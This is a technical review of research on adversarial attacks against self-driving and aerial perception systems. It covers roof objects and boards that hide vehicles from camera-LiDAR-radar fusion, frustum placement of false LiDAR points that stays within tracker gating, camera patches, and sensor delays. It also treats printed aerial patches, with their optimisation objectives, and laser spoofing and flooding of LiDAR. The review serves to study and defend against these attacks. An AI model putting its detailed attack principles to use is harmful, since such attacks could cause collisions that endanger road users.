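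On XENITH, a collection of recordings from North American cities, the object hid 43% of the vehicles that the detector had found before. The overall success rate, which also counts phantom objects, was 49.8%, compared with 9.2% for random objects. On KITTI, the overall rate was 34.7%. A vehicle counted as hidden if no reported box overlapped its true box closely enough. For a car 4.5 metres long, a box of the right size placed about 80 centimetres too far back would count as a miss, although the self-driving car might still brake for it.

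The fused detector was most vulnerable through its image input. When Tu and colleagues optimised the object against the image features alone, the attack was almost as strong as when they targeted both sensors. Optimising against LiDAR alone succeeded only 15.3% of the time on XENITH. They conclude that adding a camera protects against LiDAR attacks but makes the detector more vulnerable to attacks on both sensors. The XENITH results support this, since a LiDAR-only detector failed 32.6% of the time. On KITTI, however, the LiDAR-only detector failed 33.2% of the time, barely less often than the fused detector.

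#### Adversarial training and the remaining phantoms

Tu and colleagues reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by keeping one adversarial object throughout and updating it as the detector learned. The training lowered the attack's overall success rate on XENITH from 49.8% to 15.0% and reduced accuracy on normal data by about half a point. Adding layers that suppress noise in the image features lowered the success rate further, to 10.8%. JPEG compression had almost no effect, perhaps because an object designed to work from many angles doesn't depend on the fine detail that compression removes.

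The combined defence was much better at preventing hidden vehicles than phantoms. It reduced the share of hidden vehicles from 43% to 3.6%, but it reduced the share of attacks that created a phantom only from 11.8% to 7.5%. Many of these phantoms appeared far from the roof object because of how the detector matches pixels to LiDAR points.

A camera pixel records a direction without a distance, so two things side by side in the image may be 50 metres apart on the road. If the software matches a pixel from the roof object to a LiDAR point far behind it, the object's disturbed features end up at that distant point. An error of a few pixels is enough to cause this, and it can arise because each image feature draws on a patch of surrounding pixels or because the sensors do not record at the same moment. A camera captures the whole scene at once, while a rotating LiDAR scans it gradually. At 50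 km/h, the car moves about 70 centimetres during a 50-millisecond delay between the image and the laser measurement.

Adversarial training can make features harder to disturb but cannot correct a wrong match. Tu and colleagues therefore recommend fusion methods that account for geometry and timing. They warn that their adversarial training may not protect against other kinds of attack.

### Camera, LiDAR and radar together

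Radar is the obvious candidate for a third, independent sensor. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, attacked cameras, LiDAR and radar with flat boards near a target vehicle. Unlike MSF-ADV, which uses shape against both of its sensors, this attack affects each sensor differently. The boards' positions add or block LiDAR points where the network is sensitive. A coloured pattern misleads the camera network. A tilted metal surface blocks part of the vehicle from the radar and reflects the signal away from the receiver, like a mirror. The boards need not cover the whole vehicle, because radar software discards echoes below a threshold, and setting that threshold much lower would produce many false detections.

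The researchers drove a test car towards a parked vehicle in two places, at up to 32 km/h. Without the boards, the three sensors detected the vehicle in at least 97% of frames. With two boards carried by drones, LiDAR detected it in 4% of frames, the camera in 7% and radar in none. All three missed it in 90% of the 351 frames. Boards disguised as advertising on the vehicle gave similar results. Most of the remaining detections came in the last 10 metres. When the researchers fed the outputs into Apollo's planning software, it predicted a collision in both places, whereas without the boards it stopped 8 metres short.

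These figures make it possible to check how the protection fails. If the three sensors' misses had been independent while the boards were present, all three would have missed the vehicle in

$$0.96 \times 0.93 \times 1.00 \approx 89\%$$

of frames, almost exactly the measured 90%. A larger test on 100 KITTI scenes, with simulated radar, fits just as well: independence predicts 94%, and the measured rate was 94%. The sensors' remaining errors therefore do not need to coincide. The attack works because one attacker raises all three miss rates at once.

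In the same KITTI test, radar still detected every vehicle under an attack that did not target it. A printed roof object, similar in principle to that of Tu and colleagues, reduced camera detections to 1% and LiDAR detections to 51%. Zhu and colleagues counted a vehicle as detected if any sensor reported it, so the roof object never succeeded. Radar would help less in a car that ignored unconfirmed radar reports to avoid needless braking.

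The attack is less of a threat in practice because the attacker must know the whole perception system, choose the road and calculate the boards in advance for that place. As a defence, Zhu and colleagues retrained the system to depend less on the sensitive positions around a vehicle, but the attack still succeeded half the time on KITTI scenes.

### Newer perception systems

These experiments mostly tested an earlier generation of software. Each MSF-ADV test on recordings used one camera image and one LiDAR scan, and each network it attacked produced its own list of objects. Many newer detectors combine features from several cameras and LiDAR in a top-down map, and also use earlier data. BEVFusion and DeepInteraction, two of the detectors attacked in *AdvMTO* (2026), take six camera views, the current LiDAR scan and nine or ten earlier scans.

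An object now has to mislead a network that has seen it from several positions. *SABER* (2025), which attacks camera-only systems, cites earlier findings that bird's-eye-view maps and multiple frames generally make detectors more resistant to pixel and patch attacks. Those findings concern flat patterns and may not apply to a solid object, whose appearance changes consistently as the car approaches. Merging features does not reliably protect detectors either. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on KITTI scenes, boards designed to mislead BEVFusion cut its detection rate from 100% to 8%.

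Zhu and colleagues also found that networks which merge features tend to depend on one sensor. For BEVFusion, they attributed 81% of the possible effect on its output to LiDAR and 19% to the camera. A late-fusion method relied almost equally on three sensors. An attacker may therefore not need an object that fools every sensor. In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attack fused detectors through the camera alone.

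Direct replications are scarce, and no independent team appears to have repeated the printed-object tests of MSF-ADV on current driving software. Cao and colleagues never ran the complete attack against a full-sized self-driving car because of cost and safety. The closest successor is *AdvMTO*, which uses camera and LiDAR data from 436 scenes in nuScenes, another public collection. It tests newer software but optimises objects separately for each detector, so it still assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the system. It also changes the view of only the front camera. Other recent work has returned to single sensors, with *SABER* attacking cameras and *OBJVanish* (2025) attacking LiDAR. A 2026 conference poster by Zhu and colleagues presents their 2024 experiments again.

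## Experiments that attack one sensor of a fused driving system

An undisturbed sensor protects the car only if the fusion software uses its correct data to override the false data from the attacked sensor. Experiments on LiDAR, cameras and radar suggest that the software often fails to do this.

### False LiDAR points and the camera

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, studied an attacker who adds up to 200 false points to each LiDAR scan. The attacker can't tamper with the camera and knows nothing about the perception software. On a road, a laser aimed at the sensor would create the points, but the large-scale tests added simulated points to KITTI recordings.

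Earlier attacks of this kind put a cluster of points a few metres in front of the car, in the pattern of a partly hidden vehicle. Hallyburton and colleagues call them naive because they do not account for what the camera records. They worked well on networks that used only LiDAR, but against three of four camera-LiDAR networks they generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, and against some less than 1%. The exception was EPNet, where nearly 40% of detections were false even without an attack.

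Fusion helps here because the camera data show no vehicle where the LiDAR data suggest one. The frustum attack avoids this contradiction by placing the false points along the line of sight to a real vehicle. Suppose a point lies $X$ metres to the side of the camera, $Y$ metres above it and $Z$ metres ahead. In a simple camera model, it appears at the image position

$$(u, v) = \left(\frac{fX}{Z},\; \frac{fY}{Z}\right),$$

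where $f$ is the focal length. Doubling all three distances leaves both fractions unchanged, so every point on a straight line from the camera lands on the same pixel. A box around a car in the image therefore corresponds to a pyramid-shaped region of space, the frustum, which widens with distance. False points anywhere in the frustum fall inside the box, where the camera really does show a car.

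The image still contains a clue to the distance, because a car looks smaller from further away. A car 1.5 metres tall at 25 metres looks the same height as a vehicle 1.8 metres tall at 30 metres, and 1.8 metres is a plausible height for a van. At 50 metres the vehicle would have to be 3 metres tall. A network could in principle use apparent height to reject large shifts in distance, but it would have little basis for rejecting small ones.

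In one example, the attack placed 20 false points behind a car that had 238 real points on it. The network, Frustum PointNet, first detects a car in the image and then locates only one object in the matching frustum. It located the car at the false points, so the attack created a phantom car and hid the real one.

### How often the frustum attack works

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million attacks on three LiDAR-only and four camera-LiDAR networks, varying the number of points and their distance from the target. They tested an eighth system, Baidu's Apollo, in a driving simulator. All eight were vulnerable. In each of the seven networks, the attacker could use almost any vehicle between 15 and 40 metres away to create a phantom. At 35 metres, the attacker could also hide about half the vehicles from every network except EPNet. A random cluster of points worked about as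 well as a car-shaped pattern, so the attacker does not need to place each point precisely. Most attacks also got past detectors designed to catch false LiDAR points.

The rise from under 5% to nearly 100% exaggerates the advantage over naive attacks, because the two figures measure different things. The lower figure is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, while the higher one is the share of vehicles for which at least one of many combinations of point number and distance worked. If each of 20 placements had an independent 15% chance of success, at least one would work 96% of the time, but an attacker who had to choose a single placement in advance would usually fail. Attacks worked more often on distant vehicles and rarely when the false points were very close to the real ones, where the detector tends to merge them into one object.

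### From a false detection to a driving error

Because tracking can smooth over a single false detection, Hallyburton and colleagues added a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that predicts where an object will be next and corrects the prediction with each new detection. The filter ignores detections too far from the prediction. If $z$ is the difference between the two and $Q$ describes how much difference to expect, it accepts a detection when

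$$z^{\top} Q^{-1} z \le \tau.$$

The researchers set the limit $\tau$ so that 99% of genuine detections should pass. In one dimension, this lets a detection differ from the prediction by about 2.6 standard deviations, or 1.3 metres if the standard deviation is half a metre. An attacker who moves the false points gradually can stay within the limit, and each accepted detection shifts the next prediction in the direction the attacker wants.

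In the first of two simulated cases, the target vehicle stood at a junction 35 metres away. The attack inserted ten clusters over two seconds to imitate a vehicle accelerating towards the victim. The network detected eight. The tracker accepted all eight and predicted a collision in just over a second. In the second case, both cars were travelling at the same speed on a motorway. Five clusters in one second made the car ahead appear to pull away, which would cause adaptive cruise control to speed up towards it.

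These are two selected cases, so they don't show how often the attack would deceive a tracker. The set-up also favoured the attacker because it used Frustum PointNet with one tracker per frustum, so the tracker never had to choose between a real car and a phantom in the same direction.

For the Apollo test, the researchers recorded a simulated drive, added false points to the LiDAR data, ran Apollo on the result, and replayed its driving commands in the simulator. Apollo detected an object at the false points, braked hard and stopped in its lane. The researchers had prepared the false data beforehand, so the data could not change when the car began to brake, and the test is reliable only up to that moment. They tested only points in front of the target. They had also planned to test points behind it, but found that Apollo could barely perform evasive manoeuvres, even when a car drove straight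 at it.

Apollo uses late fusion, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that the attack succeeded because the software gave more weight to the LiDAR results than to the camera detections, which were correct.

### Camera patches against camera-LiDAR networks

Cheng and colleagues attacked only the camera, which usually contributes less to 3D detection than LiDAR. They cite scores for the detector BEVFusion-PKU on nuScenes. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as the detector finds more objects and falls with false detections, was 0.679 with both sensors, 0.649 with LiDAR alone and 0.227 with cameras alone.

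A camera attack can still succeed because of the way these networks merge features. In a simplified fusion layer, each merged feature $c$ is a weighted sum of image features $a_j$ and LiDAR features $b_k$:

$$c = \sum_j w_j a_j + \sum_k v_k b_k.$$

If an attack changes $a_1$ by $\Delta$, it changes $c$ by $w_1\Delta$, and the LiDAR terms, though still correct, do not cancel this error. A small weight $w_1$ reduces the error, but an attacker can compensate by finding a patch that makes $\Delta$ large.

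The attack assumes full knowledge of the network. It first searches for the parts of the image where changes most reduce the detection scores. In four of the six fusion networks tested, these parts were mostly on vehicles and pedestrians. In the other two, BEVFusion-PKU and the related BEVFusion-MIT, they covered the whole scene, including the road. The attack then optimises a patch for either the road or the back of a vehicle, simulating how it would look to the camera and varying its brightness and colour.

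A patch on the road lowered mean average precision from 0.824 to 0.353 on BEVFusion-PKU and from 0.886 to 0.553 on BEVFusion-MIT. The score for pedestrians fell from 0.99 to 0.24 on BEVFusion-PKU and to 0.34 on BEVFusion-MIT. The same kind of patch changed the scores of the other four networks by less than 2%.

A patch on a vehicle worked against all six fusion networks. It reduced their average confidence that the vehicle was there from 0.728 to 0.156, below the detection threshold of 0.3, and hardly affected the detection of other objects. Confidence fell by an average of 79% for the fusion networks, compared with 90% for BEVFormer, which uses only cameras. The correct LiDAR data therefore gave the fusion networks little protection.

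#### How far the results extend

Both main tests used a narrow range of scenes. The researchers optimised each patch on the first half of one recorded drive and tested it on the second half. In the road test, the car was waiting at a traffic light, so only the traffic and pedestrians changed. A separate distance test suggests that the road patch mainly threatens stopped or slow-moving cars. The patch reduced mean average precision by 59% at 9 metres, by 9% at 9.5 metres and hardly at all at 10 metres.

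For a physical test, the researchers photographed three people near a printed road patch. They substituted the photographs for the front-camera images in 30 nuScenes frames and kept the original LiDAR data, which recorded different people standing in similar positions in another place. The patch lowered the average detection score for the people from 0.672 to 0.217. The test is good evidence that a real camera can capture the patch's pattern, but because the photographs and LiDAR data came from different scenes, it is weaker evidence about how a car with both sensors would respond.

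The two vulnerable networks process images with a transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of an image. Four of the other five networks, counting BEVFormer, use ResNet, whose layers mainly process small neighbourhoods of the image. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with ResNet, its sensitive areas were concentrated more on objects. They recommend ResNet based on a map of these areas, but do not report a patch attack on the retrained network. Switching to ResNet would also not stop a patch on a vehicle, because that attack worked on every network.

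### Delaying one sensor

An attacker can also disrupt fusion without changing what any sensor measures. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes DejaVu, an attack that makes one sensor's data appear to come from a different moment. For a car moving at 50 km/h with a sensor that records ten frames a second, a delay of one frame misplaces a stationary object by about 1.4 metres.

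Li and colleagues report that delaying LiDAR data by one frame reduced mean average precision by 88.5%, and that delaying camera data by three frames reduced a standard measure of tracking accuracy by 73%. In simulation, the attack caused collisions and needless braking. The attack requires access to the vehicle's internal network, which the usual roadside attacker does not have.

### Cameras and radar

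*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, from October 2026, compares attacks on the camera with attacks on the radar in the same fusion models. It tests five open-source models on nuScenes. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to each part of the scene. Each attack changes the data from only one sensor.

They altered the camera images in eight ways. Three were ordinary blur, as dirt on a lens might cause, and four were motion blur, which sound waves can produce by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. The last imitated the distortion from an extra lens. For radar, they changed the measured distances, added ghost points or removed real ones. The table shows the effect of vertical motion blur and of each radar change at the highest strength tested. It gives the change in mean average precision for detection,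 where a fall means worse performance, and the change in average error for distance estimation, where a rise does.

| Model | Task | Camera: vertical motion blur | Radar: distances wrong by 200% | Radar: 70% of points removed | Radar: 50% ghost points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection | −25% | −4% | −3% | −2% |
| CRN | Detection | −25% | −8% | −3% | −7% |
| RC-PDA | Distance | +175% | +21% | +4% | +2% |
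| Cam&mmWave | Distance | +412% | +13% | +3% | +2% |
| DORN | Distance | +333% | +17% | +2% | +1% |

The percentages compare each model with its normal score in the same set of tests, because four of the five models had different normal scores in the camera and radar tests. RC-PDA has two sets of camera results, and the table uses the set whose normal error is closer to the normal error in the radar tests.

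Blur strength and the share of missing radar points have no common scale, so the choice of settings could exaggerate the difference between the sensors. But even the mildest vertical motion blur harmed every model more than the strongest radar change did. That blur increased the distance error by 48% for RC-PDA, 104% for DORN and 251% for Cam&mmWave. The paper reports the 251% figure for distance models in general, although it applies only to Cam&mmWave.

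The loss of detection performance may look modest because the researchers altered only the front camera. Under most kinds of strong blur or distortion, RADIANT's score levelled off near 0.27 and CRN's near 0.35. The scores probably stopped falling because the detectors had already lost most of what the front camera could contribute, and the remaining score came from the other five cameras. The 25% loss could therefore mean that a car misses most of what is directly ahead, even though its radar data are correct.

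#### Why the models depend on the camera

The researchers attribute the difference to how the models use each sensor. A camera image gives dense detail across the whole view, whereas the radar data in nuScenes are sparse. Detection models commonly propose objects from the image, then keep only the radar points that match them, and they also learn to give uncertain radar points less weight. False radar points that match no object in the image are therefore likely to have little effect. The distance models use radar measurements more directly, which would explain why false radar distances affected them more.

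The small effect of the radar attacks is also a concern. If removing 70% of the radar points hardly changes the output, the model was using little of the information in those points and will have little to fall back on when the camera fails. The study could have shown how much radar contributes under normal conditions by also reporting each model's performance without it.

How much a model relies on a sensor doesn't reliably predict how vulnerable it is to attacks on that sensor, though. BEVFusion relied mainly on LiDAR in Zhu and colleagues' tests, yet Cheng's road patch severely disrupted both versions of BEVFusion through the camera. For BEVFusion-PKU, adding cameras to LiDAR raised mean average precision by only 0.03 on nuScenes, while the patch lowered it by 0.47 in the test scene. These figures come from different sets of images, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an attack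 on a sensor that adds little accuracy can still do great damage. A sensor's contribution on ordinary data doesn't measure how strongly the network responds to inputs that were absent from its training data.

#### What stronger attacks might do

Most of the camera changes blur the image, which removes information without steering the model towards a particular error. The study therefore tests fusion against a degraded camera more than against deliberate deception. An optimised patch might do more harm while changing less of the image.

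The radar tests may also underestimate a capable attacker, because they vary the number of ghost points but do not optimise their positions to match objects in the image. The frustum attack succeeded against LiDAR by optimising positions in this way, and a similar radar attack might pass the filters that discard unmatched points. Adding 10% more points raised the detection scores slightly, so very small differences in the radar results should be given little weight. The study does not test attacks on both sensors together, and it leaves out early fusion because the researchers found no such model with open code.

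#### Design advice

The researchers recommend that fusion software estimate each sensor's reliability continuously and reduce the weight of a sensor that appears unreliable. One possible signal is disagreement about distance. If the camera and radar give distances $d_c$ and $d_r$ for the same object, with uncertainties $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$, the software could calculate

$$e = \frac{|d_c - d_r|}{\sigma_c + \sigma_r}.$$

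The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. If the camera estimates 40 metres with an uncertainty of 2 metres, and the radar estimates 25 metres with an uncertainty of 1 metre, the disagreement is 5, a strong sign that something is wrong. If the camera's uncertainty were 8 metres, the same gap would give only 1.7. A single camera is often unsure about distance, so the check is weakest where a frustum-style attack would exploit it.

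The researchers suggest predicting the current scene from earlier frames and, when two sensors disagree, distrusting the one that departs further from the prediction. That could catch a sudden attack, but the gradual frustum attack stayed close to the predictions of the attacked system's tracker, so this check might make the false data look reliable. An attacker might also make a correct sensor appear faulty, so that the software relies more on the attacked one.

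For severe failures, the researchers propose switching to a separate path that relies mainly on the remaining sensor. That path must work well enough alone, which is difficult for models that use the camera to propose objects before using the radar data. They recommend training with damaged or missing data from either sensor, then testing on kinds of damage absent from the training. They present all of this as a design framework and have not built or tested it.

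## Outdoor trials of printed patches seen from the air

An attacker who puts a printed patch on a car roof needs no access to the image file, but the printer, the weather and a distant camera all alter the pattern before it reaches the network. A few research groups have used drones, a tall building and scale models to test how well the attack still works after these changes.

Most of these trials attack object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find. Some detectors, including YOLOv3, give each box an objectness score from 0 to 1, which measures their confidence that the box contains an object. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, often 0.5. To hide a car, an attacker has to lower the score of every box around it below that threshold.

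### From the file to the overhead camera

Printing changes a patch's colours because no printer can reproduce every colour that a file can store. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured one printer's range by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours, then restricted the attack to colours within that range. The restriction weakened the attack against some networks and strengthened it against others. Outdoors, sun and shade then change the brightness of the print, and viewing it at an angle makes the pattern look compressed.

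Distance removes fine detail, because each camera pixel averages everything within a patch of ground. If the pattern has $R$ elements across a side of $s$ metres, and each camera pixel covers $g$ metres of ground, the number of elements that fall within one pixel along that side is

$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}.$$

Shrestha and colleagues used a pattern with 256 elements across 2 metres. Each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, or about 7 elements, in each direction, so it blends about 50 elements into one colour. Their program blurs the pattern to match while designing it, so the attack cannot rely on detail that the camera will not record.

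### The usual objective

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, which Du, Chen and colleagues first posted in 2021, uses an objective that recurs in later work. The program looks for the patch $P$ that minimises

$$L(P) = \max_i s_i(P) + \delta\,\mathrm{NPS}(P) + \gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(P),$$

where $s_i(P)$ is the objectness score of box $i$ in an image that contains the patch. Lowering the highest score pushes down the detection that is hardest to suppress. The weights $\delta$ and $\gamma$ set the importance of two penalties. The first is the non-printability score,

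$$\mathrm{NPS}(P) = \sum_{u,v} \min_{c \in C} \|p_{u,v} - c\|_2,$$

which adds up the distance between each pixel's colour $p_{u,v}$ and the nearest colour in a set $C$ of printable ones. The second is the total variation,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P) = \sum_{u,v} \sqrt{(p_{u,v} - p_{u+1,v})^2 + (p_{u,v} - p_{u,v+1})^2},$$

calculated for each colour channel. It grows when neighbouring pixels differ, so it discourages abrupt texture.

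The program pastes the patch into many images, each time with small random changes in size, rotation, brightness and contrast, and adjusts the patch to work across all of them.

The smoothness penalty can greatly affect how well a patch works. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) varied the penalty's weight in digital tests of a patch around a car. The patch reduced objectness scores by an average of 33% with no penalty, about 80% with a moderate one, and 47% with a very heavy one. A penalty cannot improve the best possible patch, so it probably helped the search avoid fine detail that would disappear when the program shrank the patch to fit the scene.

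In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) optimised patches to lower the average score of all detected objects, instead of the usual highest score. If an image contains three aircraft with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the usual objective targets only the first until its score drops below 0.8, while the average targets all three. Their method, AP-PA, outperformed an earlier method that used the highest score in most of their digital comparisons.

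### Designs of the trials

The same year, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues flew a drone over a property in the California desert and reached the opposite conclusion to Du's group (*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, 2022). The table compares the two trials with the physical tests of AP-PA.

| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues | Lian and colleagues |
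|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Three real cars | One real Jeep | Model aircraft, and aircraft in stored images |
| Viewpoint | Building at 40 m, drone at 60 m | Drone, mostly at about 120 m | Several angles and distances, to scale |
| Detector | YOLOv3 | Four versions of Faster R-CNN | Ten detectors in the digital tests |
| Images used to design the patch | The same two places | Public overhead images of other places | Public images of aircraft |
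| Main patch size | 1.19 by 0.84 m on the roof | 1.2 by 1.2 m | In proportion to the aircraft |
| Measure | Average score with the patch, divided by the score without it | Visible change in the detections | Change in detection probability |
| Result | Ratios from 0.20 to 0.75 | No success in any frame | Large drops for most targets |

The AP-PA tests are the weakest evidence about real flights. In one, the researchers photographed printed patches and inserted the photographs into stored aerial images. In the other, they photographed patches beside or on model aircraft. Both tests include the effects of printing and photography, and a scale model can reproduce the viewing angle and apparent size of a real aircraft. But neither test includes the long path through the air or the movement of a real camera platform. *CBA* (2023), which puts patterns on the ground around aircraft rather than on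 the aircraft, also relied on scaled tests.

### Results on real cars

From 40 metres, Du's roof patches cut the average objectness score to between 0.197 and 0.343 of its normal value. These figures cover two cars, in sun and shade, parked and moving. Results varied more from 60 metres, where the score fell to 0.208 of normal for a blue car, 0.509 for a grey one and 0.746 for a white one.

These ratios compare a car's detection score with and without the patch, and don't measure how often the software detects the car. If a car normally scores 0.95, a ratio of 0.25 lowers its score to 0.24, well below the threshold of 0.5. A ratio of 0.746 lowers it to 0.71, so the software would still report the car. An average ratio can also hide large swings between frames.

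Du and colleagues analysed 5,783 frames with patches, which is less than four minutes of video at 25 frames a second. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the frame count makes the trial look larger than it was. The uncertainty in the results depends much more on the small number of cars and places than on the number of frames.

The outdoor trial also lacked a control, because Du and colleagues did not print any patches of random noise. In the digital tests, such patches lowered scores by 29% on the street seen from 40 metres and by 51% in the car park seen from 60 metres. The printed adversarial patches reduced the scores of the three cars in the car park by 79%, 49% and 25%. The average is also 51%, so much of that reduction could have come from covering part of the roof with any pattern. The street results are more convincing because the reductions of 66% to 80% are far above the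 29% for random noise. The comparison is only rough because the digital and outdoor figures come from different images and use slightly different averages.

Shrestha and colleagues subtracted the effect of a control patch of the same size from every attack success rate. After this correction, the success rate in simulation was at most 2.6 percentage points on all four detectors. They attribute most of the uncorrected success against detectors to the mere presence of an object. The attack worked better against some segmentation networks, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes.

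The physical test with printed decals detected no transfer from simulation. The upper bound on the success rate was 13.3%, so the test does not rule out the 12.1% found in simulation. For comparison, zero successes in 21 independent attempts would give a 95% upper bound of about 13%. The result is evidence against a powerful attack, but the test could have missed a weak one.

### Roof patches, surrounding patches and weather

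Du's group also tested three strips laid on the ground around a car, a design that lets the attacker drive into the pattern without modifying the vehicle. In digital tests on the street scene, the strips reduced scores by 81%, compared with 71% for the roof patch. Woo and Lee also found surrounding strips more effective, with a reduction of 85.51% compared with 72.59% for the roof patch. Strips on only two sides gave a 67.43% reduction.

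Outdoors the order reversed, and roof patches worked better than the surrounding strips. For two parked cars in the sun, the ratios were 0.429 and 0.748 with the strips, and 0.251 and 0.285 with roof patches. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch works better because it moves with the car, whereas small placement errors or changes in view shift the strips relative to the car.

Woo and Lee present these outdoor results as their own evaluation, but the caption of their results table cites Du's paper. All eleven scores and the frame totals for both places match Du's. The two papers therefore report the same outdoor trial, and only Woo and Lee's digital results count as a repetition.

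Training patches with simulated rain, snow, fog and changes in sunlight did not reliably help. In both papers, patches trained without weather reduced objectness scores more, even on test images with simulated weather. Woo and Lee conclude that weather training is unhelpful, but mean average precision, their other measure, fell further with weather-trained patches in all six comparisons. On ordinary test images, for example, the roof patch trained without weather reduced objectness scores by 73% and lowered mean average precision to 5.98%, while the weather-trained version reduced scores by 54% and lowered precision to 4.10%.

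Both results are possible because precision depends on how the detector ranks correct and false boxes, as well as on the average drop in score. Du and colleagues printed only patches trained without weather, so their trial cannot show whether patches trained with weather work better outdoors.

### Why the desert patches failed

Hartnett and colleagues instead optimised their patch to raise the detector's whole training loss. In digital tests, this produced many false boxes inside the patch and sometimes suppressed detections of real objects nearby. They looked for both effects in 22 videos but found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

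Two checks narrow down the cause. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches produced false detections, so printing had not destroyed the pattern. Patches pasted digitally into the desert images also worked, so the detector was vulnerable in that setting. The main remaining explanations are the changes in light and in the size of the patch in the image.

Size is the more likely explanation. Hartnett and colleagues designed one patch to be 160 pixels wide in satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels, or 48 metres on the ground, but printed it 1.2 metres wide, about 40 times smaller. The drone flew much closer than a satellite, which made up for some of the difference. If a video frame 1,920 pixels wide covered 150 metres of desert, the patch would still be only about 16 pixels across, a tenth of its original size. In a digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed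 its effect entirely.

One patch was trained at random sizes between half and twice the original and did no better, but that range would not include a tenfold reduction. Du's group kept the patch close to its true size relative to the cars and trained it on images of the same street or car park. They also assumed full knowledge of the detector, while the desert trial tested each patch both on the detector it was designed for and on others.

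The type of detector probably matters less. Faster R-CNN withstood the desert patches but was the easier target in the digital tests of AP-PA, where patches on aircraft cut its average precision to 33% of its normal level, compared with 59% for YOLOv3. The quality of the individual detector could still matter. One of the desert versions scored only 0.05 in mean average precision on its own test images, against 0.22 for the baseline from the competition that supplied the images.

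The effect of altitude is harder to isolate. Du's roof patches worked less well from 60 metres than from 40 on the two cars seen from both heights, but the place, the camera and the patch had also changed. No trial varied only the altitude.

Du and colleagues call physical attacks a realistic threat, whereas Hartnett and colleagues see no immediate threat to safety-critical systems. The evidence supports the first conclusion for an attacker who knows the detector and can photograph the site beforehand. The desert trial shows that a patch designed without this preparation can fail completely, but its researchers acknowledge that other methods might succeed. They also argue that a patch matters only if it works at least as well as ordinary camouflage or a decoy, a comparison none of these trials made.

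### From drones to satellites

The roof patch measured 1.19 by 0.84 metres. In a drone image with 2-centimetre pixels, it would span

$$\frac{1.19}{0.02} \approx 59 \quad \text{by} \quad \frac{0.84}{0.02} = 42 \text{ pixels}.$$

Sharp commercial satellite images typically have pixels of about 30 centimetres, for which the same calculation gives

$$\frac{1.19}{0.30} \approx 4 \quad \text{by} \quad \frac{0.84}{0.30} \approx 3 \text{ pixels}.$$

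In a satellite image, the patch would shrink from about 2,500 pixels (59 by 42) to about 11. Its edges would seldom line up with the pixel grid, so usually only about six pixels would show nothing but the patch. The strips around the car were 20 centimetres wide, narrower than one satellite pixel. To cover 59 by 42 satellite pixels, a patch would have to measure about 18 by 13 metres, far larger than a car.

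A patch that covers few pixels might still work, because detectors often work on reduced images. Woo and Lee's software shrank each image to 256 by 256 pixels before detection, and their roof patch worked in digital tests. If such an image covered 30 metres of ground, the patch would have occupied only about 10 by 7 pixels. But those tests do not show that it would work at 4 by 3 pixels or when seen through the whole atmosphere, so drone results do not establish a threat to satellite analysis.

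Larger targets, such as aircraft, leave more room for patches. *ColorFD* hides aircraft with several plain-coloured squares, which have no fine texture for distance to blur, and reports that the squares also worked under real imaging conditions. Patterns on the surrounding ground can be larger still. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023) found that these patterns worked better when they were bigger and closer to the target.

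A search of research preprints found no trial in which a real satellite photographed an adversarial patch. The search did not cover news reports or other websites, and military tests might never be published. Czaja and colleagues were among those who simulated physical patches instead, using information stored with each image to align the patch with the scene. They said a next step was to simulate the sensor more realistically.

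*Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (2021) explains why its attack was tested only on a computer. The attack aims to make software on board a satellite mistake clear ground for cloud, and it needs a pattern of about 100 by 100 pixels. At 20 metres per pixel, the pattern would cover 4 square kilometres, which was beyond an academic budget, although the researchers point out that some solar farms and airports are much larger. They also could not arrange for a satellite to photograph the pattern, because they neither controlled one nor knew precisely how it operated.

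## Hardware tests against vehicle LiDAR

An attacker can shine light directly into a LiDAR sensor, whereas a printed patch must still work when a distant camera images it. The sensor generally can't distinguish its own laser's light from an attacker's, and a pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds late makes an object seem 15 metres farther away.

Researchers have tested attacks on real vehicle LiDAR sensors since 2015, first in laboratories and later on cars driving on test roads. Nearly all the physical tests targeted systems that detected objects with LiDAR alone.

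### How false light becomes false points

The sensor takes a point's direction from where its laser was pointing, so a false pulse can change the point's distance but not its direction. To create a phantom car, the attacker has to time a pulse for each point as the laser sweeps across the chosen place.

The first attack of this kind relayed the LiDAR's own pulses back to it. A relayed pulse can't arrive sooner than an echo from the attacker's position, so the false points always appear farther away than the attacker. To place them closer, the attacker must predict when the sensor will fire next. An attacker who can do that can also remove a real object by moving its points so close to the sensor or so far away that the software discards them.

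Flooding needs no such prediction. The attacker sends a rapid stream of pulses, which mask the real echo. If the pulses are a time $T$ apart, the next false pulse can arrive at any moment within that time, so each affected point lands at a random distance between 0 and

$$\frac{c\,T}{2}.$$

A car then appears as scattered points that the detector no longer recognises as a car. Flooding, like jamming, gives the attacker little control, but that is enough to hide a pedestrian.

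### Tests on one older sensor

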